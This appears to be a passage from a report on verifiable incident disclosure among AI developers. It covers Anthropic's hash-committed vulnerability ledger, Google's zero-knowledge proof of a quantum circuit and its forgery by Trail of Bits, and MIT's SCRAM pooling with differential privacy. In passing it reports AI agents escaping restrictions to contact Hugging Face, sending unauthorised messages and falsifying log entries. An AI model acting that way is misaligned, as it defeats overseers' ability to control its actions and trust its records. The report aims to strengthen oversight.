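Anthropic can't reveal a different text for an entry, but it can replace the entry. When it edits a finding's details, it adds the new version's hash to the ledger as a separate entry and marks the old one as withdrawn. It also withdraws findings that turn out to be wrong or that repeat a known issue.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the list, and each entry is binding, but Anthropic can commit several versions of a finding before anyone reads it. An entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only the hash and the commitment date, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic dropped a false alarm, fixed a spelling mistake or rewrote an embarrassing explanation.

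Withdrawals are fairly common. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that 245 of the ledger's 2,736 entries (9%) had been withdrawn as of around early September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities. He found only two entries marked as duplicates, but Anthropic announced in its 2 November update that many of its reported findings had been duplicates. It lowered three of its totals and explained the change on the site.

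Most of these withdrawals are probably innocent, because a model that scans hundreds of projects will often find the same bug twice. The same rules would be more worrying for incidents, because a developer could commit to a frank account in the first week, replace it with a more flattering one after legal review, and later open only the second. To prevent this, the developer could link each withdrawn entry to its replacement and open both on the same day. Readers would then see what had changed, and a developer making an honest correction would lose little by showing the earlier version.

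Anthropic can also undo a reveal after publication by taking down the report and the JSON document, while keeping the hash and the identifiers on the page. Anyone who saved the document can still verify it against the hash, but later visitors have to take Anthropic's word.

### Dates that come from Anthropic's own records

Each entry has a "date committed", which Anthropic takes from its internal records. Anthropic warns that this date may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore can't use the date to determine when Anthropic became bound to the text.

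For example, Anthropic dates the commitment for one wolfSSL finding, the forged certificates, to 26 March, 57 days before the ledger went public. It dates the commitment for another, the sparse document, to 7 May and the reveal to 20 May, so both came before the ledger was public. The public therefore received the second hash and its text together, and the hash adds no evidence that Anthropic had the text any earlier.

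The text can also show that it was written late. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes a flaw and cites a public advisory of 9 April about it. If the hash covers that passage, Anthropic must have computed the hash after the advisory appeared, whatever date the ledger gives.

The reveal dates have a similar weakness. According to Garrity, the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September, so the listed date was often not the day a finding became public. Anthropic gives 17 August as the reveal date for the flaw in wolfSSL's memory handling, but its notes refer to an update of 26 August.

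None of this suggests that Anthropic falsified a date. A company that starts a ledger after the work has begun will naturally enter older findings with the dates in its files. But readers have no independent evidence to check those dates against.

### What an independent timestamp would add

An independent timestamp is evidence from a third party that a hash existed by a certain time. In the simplest version, the developer sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the pair with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. The service never sees the document, so it can't leak its contents. It could still lie about the time, perhaps in collusion with the developer, so a cautious developer would use two or three unrelated services.

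One timestamp can cover the whole list if the developer arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each pair of values together, then each pair of results, until one value remains, and timestamps that value. To prove that one entry belonged to a list of 7,349, the developer has to supply 13 other hashes, because 2^13 is 8,192, the first power of two above 7,349. With 64-byte hashes, the proof is 832 bytes long.

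Timestamping the full list would also let outsiders check Anthropic's promise never to remove a hash. If a developer quietly deleted an entry, the final value would change, and anyone with the earlier list could show which entry was missing.

Anthropic already publishes a hash of the data behind each dated snapshot of the site. The hash helps readers confirm that the figures on the page match the downloadable record, but since both come from Anthropic, it cannot establish when either existed. It would be much stronger evidence of the date if outsiders recorded it. Coopersmith made a small outside record when he copied the totals into a message to a mailing list whose archive Anthropic doesn't control. Had he also copied a hash covering the ledger, his message would have let readers verify every entry as it stood on 23 May. The April hashes are better dated than the early ledger entries because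 Anthropic published them in an article that readers could save that day.

Reliable dates are especially valuable when two parties find the same problem. Garrity identified 18 revealed findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If Anthropic had found some of those flaws first, an outside timestamp from before the patch would prove it. Rival developers could similarly dispute who knew of a danger and when. If Anthropic had timestamped a commitment in the week it detected each of the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, readers could have measured the delay without relying on the company's word.

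A timestamp settles only the date, not whether the document is accurate or the only version.

### What makes Anthropic open an entry

Anthropic's disclosure policy determines when a finding becomes public. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* argued in June that the policy contradicts itself. In one passage, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier. In another, it says it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The passages are consistent if the first refers to a summary. Anthropic may also grant a 14-day extension or change a deadline in extenuating circumstances, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that an entry is overdue.

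When Garrity checked the ledger nearly three weeks after the launch, it had not changed. It showed 27 fixed findings, while ten others had passed 90 days without a reveal and another 168 would do so within a month. Anthropic then updated the site in August. No court or contract appears to enforce the schedule, so the main pressure on the company is embarrassment when critics count its late entries, as Garrity could because the ledger is public.

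Once Anthropic has reported a flaw, the maintainers also know the details and can publish their own advisory without waiting for the ledger. When an incident happens inside a developer's own systems, often no outside party knows the details. If the developer never opens the commitment, perhaps nobody else can describe what happened.

### What rivals can read before any opening

A competitor can learn a good deal from the site without ever seeing an opened entry. On 2 November, the site showed that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws. It also showed the date and severity ratings for entries already reported to maintainers. Nine of the ten newest entries were dated 31 October and rated "high" by both Claude and a security firm. The tenth, dated 1 November, was still in the first stage.

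The site also publishes a comparison of Claude's severity ratings with those of the firms. The ratings matched exactly on 88.0% of 1,868 findings and were within one level of each other on 97.9%. Agreement was lower on the 302 findings Claude rated critical, where the firms gave the same rating to only 170, or 56%. Rivals can learn from this where Claude's judgement is weak, and many companies would keep such a test result confidential.

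Changes in the count over time reveal more. Garrity reported 23,019 candidates in June and 26,153 about three months later, an increase of 3,134. The count grew by another 11,813 over the following two months or so. A competitor might suspect that a better model, more computing power or a delayed update caused the faster growth. Counts and dates can support much finer inferences than these.

Anthropic presumably sees a benefit in publishing these numbers because doing so promotes what its models can do. A developer would not see the same benefit in publishing a running total of its own failures.

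### Whether later reviews support the early claims

In an April post, Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands of additional high- and critical-severity flaws. Experts had manually reviewed only 198 of the reports by then. Their severity ratings matched Claude's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if those results held consistently for the remaining reports, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

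The 198 were not a random sample, because Anthropic first sent reviewers the bugs it considered most severe. This was a larger weakness than the sample's size, since a random sample of 198 would have given the 89% a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The hashes could not make up for this, because fifteen commitments, even if each opens to a genuine exploit, provide very little evidence about thousands of other findings.

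By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, 32 times as many as in April, and confirmed 6,009 of them (94.2%), which supports the April claim that most findings that reach a reviewer are real. Their exact agreement with Claude on severity was 88.0%, almost the same as in the first sample.

It leaves more room for doubt about how much the findings matter. The 94.2% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic selected and engaged the firms. It had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and acknowledges that these may include false positives. More than 31,000 candidates had not been reviewed by any firm.

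Maintainers tend to rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among findings that had ratings from both in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In both opened wolfSSL documents, Claude and the firm rated the flaw "high", but the maintainers rated one medium and the other low. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects applying their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it assesses a flaw. That is reasonable, but the maintainers also know best how people use their software.

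Garrity also questioned the share of confirmed findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because patches take a long time to arrive and Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever it edits the details, so a withdrawn entry need not be a false finding. His other complaint, that the dashboard and the ledger disagreed, is harder to answer. In September the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws but the ledger showed only 202 fixed, and the totals for published advisories also differed. Some of the gap may come from fixes whose details were still secret, but readers could not confirm this.

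### Adapting the ledger to a developer's own incidents

The same basic method would work for incident data with few changes apart from the added nonce. A developer could also open an entry privately by giving a rival the document and the nonce, which the rival could then check against the public ledger.

Anthropic's disclosure window depends on when a flaw is reported to its maintainer and when the maintainer patches it. For its own incidents, a developer would be both the reporter and the maintainer, so it could delay the reveal indefinitely by declaring the fix unfinished. A fixed deadline would prevent this if someone outside the company had to approve any extension.

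Incident reports would also need a separate commitment and nonce for each field, so that the developer could keep training details secret when they did not contribute to the incident.

A ledger for competing developers should show less about each incident than Anthropic's does before the entry is opened. Severity ratings and detection dates would help a rival connect an unopened entry with a known outage or a delayed product. Developers could hide the dates and number of real incidents by publishing entries on a fixed schedule, with random filler when they have no incident to report, but only if they also left out the headline totals that Anthropic displays.

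The hardest change concerns incentives. Anthropic gains publicity from every flaw Claude finds in someone else's software, so it has reason to list as many as possible, and the outside firms guard against exaggeration. A developer listing its own failures has reason to leave some out, so the reviewers would have to search the company's internal alerts and logs for incidents missing from the ledger.

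## Proving a claim without showing the method: Google's quantum circuit

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove one statement about a document without revealing the document. A hash commitment, such as an entry in Anthropic's ledger, reveals nothing about the document until the developer opens the commitment, which usually means disclosing the whole document.

In March 2026 Google used such a proof to support a claim about breaking cryptography while withholding the method. The secret was a design for a quantum computer rather than an incident report, but the case shows fairly clearly what this kind of proof can and cannot do. Within about two months, outsiders had forged a proof that Google's code accepted and had worked out their own method that performed as well as Google's.

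### Google's claim

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum. Most of them work at Google Quantum AI. The paper came out on 30 March, according to Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026), and Google announced it the next day.

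Breaking a key means solving the discrete logarithm problem on an elliptic curve, the same kind of problem whose difficulty makes Pedersen commitments binding. Babbush and colleagues claim that a quantum computer could do this with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made of many physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine the running time. They estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly 20 times as many physical qubits.

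Google's team had published its circuits before. This time it worried that attackers could use them, but it also thought that figures without evidence would look unscientific and might damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to publish proofs in the same way.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

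A zero-knowledge proof involves a public program and a secret input, the witness. The prover wants to convince a verifier that it knows a witness the program accepts. The proof system needs three properties:

- Completeness: a prover that knows such a witness can always convince an honest verifier.
- Soundness: a prover that doesn't know one has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
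- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Formally, the verifier could have produced everything it sees by itself, without the witness.

The small group from the Pedersen example is enough to demonstrate all three. In that group g is 2, h is 3, and the exponent x for which 2^x = 3 modulo 23 is 8. A prover can show that it knows x without revealing it, using a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr:

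1. The prover picks a random number k, say 5, and sends a = 2^5, which is 9 modulo 23.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover answers with s = k + cx (mod 11). Here that is 5 + 24 = 29, which reduces to 7.
4. The verifier checks that g^s = a × h^c. Both sides are 13, because 2^7 is 128 and 9 × 3^3 is 243.

An honest prover always passes, because g^(k + cx) equals g^k × h^c. A prover that could answer two different challenges for the same a could calculate x from the two answers, so a prover that doesn't know x can prepare for only one challenge. Its chance of passing is 1 in 11 here and about 1 in 2^256 in a group of realistic size. The exchange reveals nothing about x, because anyone could choose s and c first and then calculate an a that fits. It convinces the verifier only because the prover had to send a before seeing c.

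An exchange like this proves nothing to anyone who wasn't present. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir solved that problem in 1986 by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of the claim and the prover's first message. The prover can't predict the hash, and anyone can check the proof later.

### What Google's program checked

The witness in Google's proof was a circuit of up to 17 million operations. It performs a single step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the cost. Google used only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate, so its program could test the circuit by running it. The program did four things:

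1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and published it with the limits the circuit had to meet.
2. It generated 9,024 test inputs from the circuit's own bytes, using the hash function SHAKE256.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the result.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and checked them against the limits.

Google proved this for two circuits, one with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

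The program ran inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes an ordinary program and proves that it did so correctly. SP1 recorded the state of a simulated processor over billions of cycles, proved the record in pieces and merged the proofs into one. It then wrapped the result in a second kind of proof, Groth16, which is short and adds the zero-knowledge property. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it.

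A verifier learns the hash, the limits and the fact that the circuit passed. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the statement also reveals two design choices, both already common in the field. The circuit stays secret, including whatever lets it use far fewer computing resources than earlier ones.

Since the tests depend on the circuit, Google could not choose easy ones. It could, however, have changed the circuit in some trivial way and tried again with new tests. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe an open competition with similar rules, in which participants could add pairs of operations that cancel out and search for a version that passed every test. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with a probability of

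0.99^9024 ≈ 2^−130,

so no realistic search would succeed. But if a circuit is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs, about one version in 8,300 passes. The proof therefore supports the claim that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, which is all that Google claimed and is enough for the attack.

The headline figures also depend on arithmetic that the proof does not cover. The full attack needs 28 point additions, each with a table lookup that costs another 3 × 2^16 gates. For the circuit with fewer gates, that gives

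(2,100,000 + 196,608) × 28 ≈ 64 million,

which is below the claimed 70 million. Readers can check this themselves, but Symbolic Software wanted a fuller analysis of how small errors in each addition would affect the whole attack. As a rough guide, if each of the 28 additions independently spoiled 1% of the computation, about 75% would survive, so an attacker might occasionally have to run it again.

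### The forged proof

On 2 April, the security consultant Marin Ivezic wrote on a public mailing list that Google's proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim (Ivezic, 2026, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*). Fifteen days later, the security firm Trail of Bits published its own proof, which Google's original verification code accepted. The proof was for a circuit that supposedly needed 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, but actually used almost six million of those gates (Trail of Bits, 2026, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*).

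Trail of Bits exploited two mistakes in the program that Google ran inside SP1 and Groth16. It did not break either system. The program did not check that the number identifying each operation's type was valid, presumably to save computing time. Given a carefully chosen invalid number, the program skipped the code that counted a gate but still ran the code that performed it. The program also failed to check that a gate's two inputs and its output were different qubits. By using the same qubit for all three, Trail of Bits could reset it to zero, which no real quantum gate of that type can do.

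Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits accepts that the scientific claims still stand. The revised paper has the same date as the forgery and lists a new verification key, the value that ties a proof to one exact program.

The forged proof correctly showed that the program had accepted the circuit. The mistake was to assume that the program would accept only circuits that met Google's description. Nobody could have told from the original proof alone whether Google's circuit had exploited the same flaws. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than eliminating it. Google deserves some credit for publishing the program with good documentation, since outsiders found the flaws only after it did so.

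The proof systems can fail too. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* reported in March 2026 that six systems other than SP1 could accept proofs of false statements because they did not always include the public claim in the hash that produces the challenge. In Schnorr's protocol, the equivalent error would be to hash a but not h. A cheating prover could then choose a, learn the challenge, and calculate an h that passes the check without knowing h's exponent.

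### How long the method stayed secret

On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published open circuits with similar results in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. One used 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates, which is slightly more qubits but fewer gates than Google's smaller circuit. Ivezic (2026) counted 63 days between Google's paper and Schrottenloher's in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

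Gidney (2026), who designed Google's circuits, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he was not surprised, because his team had already described the key technique in an earlier paper on a different algorithm. He also thought that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can help them find one. He further objected that a proof tells criminals whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

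By late July the competition had produced a circuit with 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, though for a somewhat easier version of the task. Long and colleagues adapted it to the form the attack requires, which increased it to 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates. The adapted version gave correct results on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. Because anyone can inspect these circuits, they make Google's estimates more credible than its proof did.

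Gidney's second objection also applies to AI developers. If a developer proves that its agent completed a difficult attack, rivals learn that such an agent is possible, even if they learn nothing about how to train one.

### Proofs that software is vulnerable

Researchers had already used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a program contains a security flaw without revealing the flaw. The US defence research agency DARPA funded much of this work through its SIEVE programme. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes early demonstrations by two teams. Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock through an undisclosed flaw in the lock's microcontroller. Its proofs took between 23 and 256 seconds to verify. The other team, from the research company Galois, took about eight minutes to prove that GRIT, a small image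 converter, contained a known flaw.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to larger programs. The program is public and the witness is an input that triggers the flaw. The proof shows that running the program on this input causes a particular kind of error, such as writing outside a block of memory, within a stated number of steps. Cuéllar and colleagues tested the method on GRIT, the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, using flaws that were already public. The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

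| Program | Steps executed | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These times come from a server with 128 processor cores. For OpenSSL, the system proved only about ten steps a second. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* reports that, over the programme, the time for GRIT fell from 17 minutes in October 2020 to 93 seconds in March 2024.

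The proofs leak a little information. A verifier learns the class of error and an upper limit on the number of steps. For Heartbleed, the verifier also learns something about the types of instruction involved, but not which part of OpenSSL contains the error.

Unlike Google's proof, these were interactive, so they convinced only the verifier that took part. A developer might prefer this when it reports to a single rival, because the rival could not use the exchange to convince a journalist.

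### Proving that a committed log fails a test

A developer could use the same method for an incident by publishing a hash commitment to the log and then proving this statement: "I know a log and a nonce that match this commitment, and the public test returns 'fail' for this log." For example, the test might return "fail" if the network requests in the log show that an agent supposed to be offline received a reply from an outside address. A log of the July attack on Hugging Face would fail that test. Rivals would learn that the committed log records such a run, but not which model was involved, what it was asked to do or how it reasoned.

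The program would only have to hash the log and scan it, which takes much less computation than proving that a model produced it. Even a model with a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, needs about two billion arithmetic operations to generate one token (a word or part of one), which is roughly the scale of Google's entire simulation. Specialised methods for neural networks reduce the work, but proving a long run by a frontier agent would still take a great deal of computation.

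The developer should pad the log to a standard length so that the proof doesn't reveal how long the agent ran. The test also needs the checks that Google's program lacked. If the test accepts badly formed entries, a developer could write a log that fails it but doesn't describe anything an agent could have done. Someone other than the developer should choose the test, because the developer could write one that every log fails.

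Such proofs would also help enforce Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule. A clearing house could require each contributor to prove that its log fails a recognised test, so that an empty file would no longer qualify.

However, knowing that a rival's agent escaped does not tell a developer how to contain its own. Symbolic Software similarly complains that Google's proof lets other researchers verify a claim but not understand or improve the method. The developer that had the incident would still have to publish the lesson in ordinary language. It would be sensible to release the test and the remedy openly, and use a proof to show that they come from a recorded incident.

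### Why a valid proof can rest on a false log

Believing Google's proof doesn't require trusting Google's records, because the proof is about the circuit itself. If the circuit adds points correctly within the limits, it doesn't matter who designed it or when. The same is true of an exploit, since an input that makes OpenSSL leak a password does so whoever wrote it. A log is different because it describes an event that happened elsewhere. A developer could invent a log, commit to it and prove that it fails the test, and the proof would still be valid.

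A developer might invent a failure in order to qualify for other companies' reports or to send rivals looking for a problem that doesn't exist. It would have a stronger motive to prove that none of its committed logs fails the test. If one of 2,000 runs failed, the developer could commit to only the other 1,999 logs and still produce a valid proof, because the proof can't show that the committed logs include every run.

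A causal explanation is even harder to prove. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training them to work together. A proof could show that a committed training record contains many rewards for teamwork and that unauthorised messages became more common over time, but not that the messages would have been rarer without the rewards. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the rewards and compare the two. A proof could then confirm the comparison, but it could not rule out other important differences between the training runs.

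### What signed logs and an auditor would add

Signatures would make a log harder to fake. The system that records an agent's actions could include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and sign the entry as it is recorded. If anyone later removed or changed an entry, the hashes would no longer match. The developer could prove that the signatures are valid without showing the log, because the proof program can check them along with the test.

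This helps only if the developer can't sign whatever it likes. A cloud provider or a tamper-resistant chip could hold the signing key. The recorder also has to be inaccessible to the agents, or it could sign falsified entries, like those some of OpenAI's agents made.

To show that no run is missing, the system that launches agents could number each run and sign the total. The developer would then have to commit to a log for every number. The total would still omit runs started outside this system, so an auditor should compare it with an independent source, such as the cloud provider's bills.

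An auditor can also check a random sample. Suppose the bills list 2,000 runs and 100 of them have no genuine log. An auditor who examines 60 runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only one run lacks a genuine log, the chance is 3%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose frequent omissions, but unlikely to find a single serious incident that someone has deliberately hidden.

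The auditor should draw its sample after the developer has committed to the full list. If a hash of the list determined the sample, as the circuit's bytes determined Google's tests, the developer could reorder the list until the sample missed the hidden run, which would happen with about 97% of orderings.

An auditor's judgement is more useful than a proof for establishing the cause of an incident. No test program could have settled the disagreement between METR and OpenAI over why the agents went to Hugging Face. But once an auditor has examined a log and signed the commitment to it, the developer can prove further facts about that log to rivals as questions come up. The rivals would have to trust the auditor about where the log came from, but could check each later claim themselves.

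## Pooling incident figures by encrypted computation: MIT's SCRAM

A zero-knowledge proof about a log covers one company's records. To find out how often agents escape their restrictions across the industry, or which safeguards fail most often, developers would have to combine their records. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, so nobody has to read all the data. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it in 2020 to pool figures on cyberattacks from large companies, which, like AI developers, worried about their reputation and what competitors might learn.

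### What the companies learned

*SCRAM*, short for Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), reports results from six companies and 49 security incidents. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* gives the figures as seven companies and 50 incidents, and adds that the companies had an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue.

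The researchers asked each company which of nearly 200 standard security measures it had adopted. They also asked how much money it had lost to attacks over two years, and which measures had failed in each attack. SCRAM returned only figures for the whole group, such as the total loss linked to the failure of each measure.

Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels that computers use to exchange data), and managing security logs poorly. The port losses were the most surprising, because every company had said it blocked such ports. A company that knew only its own loss might have blamed a mistake specific to itself, but the pooled figures suggest that port blocking often fails in practice.

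The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small and that a total could reveal the size of a single large incident. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* also quotes them as saying that many companies wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes SCRAM as a relatively simple prototype that could only count and add. Staff had to enter the data by hand on computers without a network connection, and one company got the format wrong, which is hard to catch when nobody else may look at the data.

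### How SCRAM added figures it could not read

SCRAM uses threshold homomorphic encryption, according to a Belfer Center notice for a talk by Daniel Weitzner, one of its creators. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add encrypted numbers and obtain the encrypted sum without decrypting anything. "Threshold" means that several parties each hold a piece of the decryption key and must cooperate to use it. In outline, the computation has four steps:

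1. The companies jointly create a key that anyone can use to encrypt. Each company keeps its own secret piece of the matching decryption key.
2. Each company encrypts its figures and sends them to a central server.
3. The server adds the encrypted figures position by position, as if it were adding up identical spreadsheets.
4. Each company applies its piece of the key to the encrypted totals. The totals become readable only when every company has done so.

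A thief who broke into the server would find only encrypted files, whereas an intermediary such as the proposed SAFE exchange would hold readable reports. But an encrypted total looks just like one company's encrypted file, so a dishonest server could send out a single company's file in place of the total. If everyone unlocked it, that company's figures would be exposed. The companies can prevent this by themselves repeating the addition on the encrypted files. Any company can block the result by withholding or losing its piece of the key.

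### Adding three numbers with secret shares

A simpler technique, secret sharing, is enough to compute a sum. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) proposed it for financial firms, so that the public could see the risk in the whole system without seeing any firm's trade secrets.

Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 7 and 2 incidents in a quarter. They do all their arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each developer splits its figure into three shares by choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to the figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two developers.

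| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 61 | 18 | 25 | 4 |
| B's figure | 33 | 90 | 84 | 7 |
| C's figure | 47 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| Subtotal (mod 100) | 41 | 13 | 59 | 13 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and announces the subtotal. The subtotals of 41, 13 and 59 add up to 113, which reduces to 13, the correct total. Before the announcement, B and C could have compared their shares of A's figure, 18 and 25, and learned nothing about it, because the missing share, and therefore A's figure, could be any number from 0 to 99. Five developers would need to exchange only 20 shares and announce five subtotals.

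A dishonest participant can give everyone else a false total. If C adds 50 to its subtotal, A and B will believe that the total is 63, while C knows that it is 13. Pedersen commitments would expose this if the developers made them in advance and also used secret shares to add up the nonces, because the totals would then have to match the product of the commitments. An auditor could later make C open its commitment and compare the figure with C's records.

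### What a correct total gives away

Multiparty computation hides everything except what the participants can work out from the result, which can be a lot in a small group. Suppose a fourth developer, D, joins with 6 incidents, and the four publish a total of 19. If A, B and C share their figures with each other, they can subtract their combined 13 from the total to get D's figure. Encryption can't prevent this, because they need only the published total and their own numbers. With two participants, each can work out the other's figure without anyone's help.

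A change in membership has the same effect. If E joins later and the group recalculates the same quarter, a rise in the total from 19 to 22 shows that E had 3 incidents. The companies that wanted to see SCRAM's first results before contributing would have run this risk if MIT had added them to the same dataset. If the totals cover different periods, the difference gives only an estimate, because the other members' figures may also have changed.

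Public information makes it even easier to work out one developer's figure from a pooled total. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) warns that correct statistics can breach privacy when combined with other information. If three of four AI developers announce all their incidents, any reader can subtract those from the total to find the fourth's number.

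SCRAM's team made this kind of calculation in a later study, *Mind the Gap*. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 companies in one industry group on incidents between January 2021 and June 2023 that cost more than $5,000. Three of the companies reported four incidents, with losses totaling $580,000. The results also showed that two of the three lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and the third between $5,000 and $50,000.

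To build a risk model, Reynolds and colleagues needed to estimate the largest loss. They subtracted $50,000 for each of the two other companies, which left $480,000, and settled on $450,000 to allow for uncertainty. The published bands alone put the largest loss between $265,000 and $500,000.

A participant could have estimated the largest loss more closely. If the company with the second-largest loss had lost $100,000, it could have subtracted that amount and concluded that the largest loss was between $430,000 and $475,000. It still wouldn't have known which of the other 24 companies had suffered that loss. In a group of five AI developers, a participant would have at most four companies to consider.

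*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) used linear programming to make such deductions systematically. This method can find the smallest and largest values of a hidden number that fit all the published ones. The paper showed that SCRAM's results could reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The study of 25 companies produced 161 separate figures, so an attacker would have had many to combine.

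### Differential privacy with five participants

The standard remedy is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006. Instead of the exact total, the participants publish the total plus random noise, so that no single participant's entry has much influence on what readers see. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one participant's entry, and for any set S of possible results,

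Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one entry as under another. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to have had no incidents or ten. After seeing the published figure, the rival can be at most 73% sure of either, even if it knows every other developer's numbers.

The usual way to achieve this for a total is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale is b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one participant can change the total. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/b).

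Suppose each of five developers can enter any number from 0 to 10, and the true total is 20. Then Δ is 10, and with ε = 1 the scale is also 10. The published figure will be wrong by more than 10 with probability e^(−1), or 37%. The margin that covers 95% of cases is

10 × ln 20 ≈ 30,

so readers could hardly tell a quarter with 20 incidents from one with none. With 500 companies and a true total of 2,000, the same margin would be only 1.5%. Raising ε to 5 would cut the margin to 6, but the rival in the earlier example could then become 99.3% sure.

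Yes-or-no questions need less noise, because one answer changes the count by at most 1. But if two of the five developers report that a monitor failed, and ε is again 1, the published count will round to 2 only 39% of the time. Every further question about the same developers weakens their protection. If they answer 22 questions with ε = 1 for each, the combined guarantee is ε = 22, which is practically worthless.

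Participants can add the noise themselves instead of relying on a trusted party. *Privacy-preserving aggregation of time-series data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to do this before uploading encrypted figures, so that the party that sums the figures learns only a noisy total for each period. The noise still makes the total less accurate.

Two MIT students supervised by members of the SCRAM team looked for alternatives. Pence's *Beyond Cryptography* proposed "deniable privacy" for counts, because SCRAM had few contributors and could tolerate little noise. Magrefty also found existing methods inadequate for small datasets and proposed two others. One turns each number into yes-or-no questions that participants answer with some randomness, and the other groups similar values and publishes a summary of each group. These methods may balance privacy and accuracy better than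 ordinary differential privacy does, but none can remove the conflict between the two. If the published total for five developers is accurate to within one incident, four of them can always collude to work out the fifth's figure just as accurately.

A small group can protect itself better by publishing less. For example, five developers could compute only whether at least three of them had seen a certain failure. Four of them together could then deduce the fifth's answer only if exactly two of the four had said yes. This comparison takes more than addition, so the original SCRAM couldn't have done it, but multiparty computation can.

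### Which lessons survive aggregation

Incident rates remain useful when pooled, and encrypted computation can hide the sensitive figures used to calculate them. Developers might want to know how many serious incidents occur per million agent runs without revealing their numbers of runs, which give some indication of their computing power. They could compute the pooled rate under encryption and publish only that. If together they had 12 incidents in 4 million runs, the published rate would be 3 per million, and each developer could privately compare it with its own. Reynolds and colleagues did something similar by giving each company the group's averages and a spreadsheet for comparing its own security with them.

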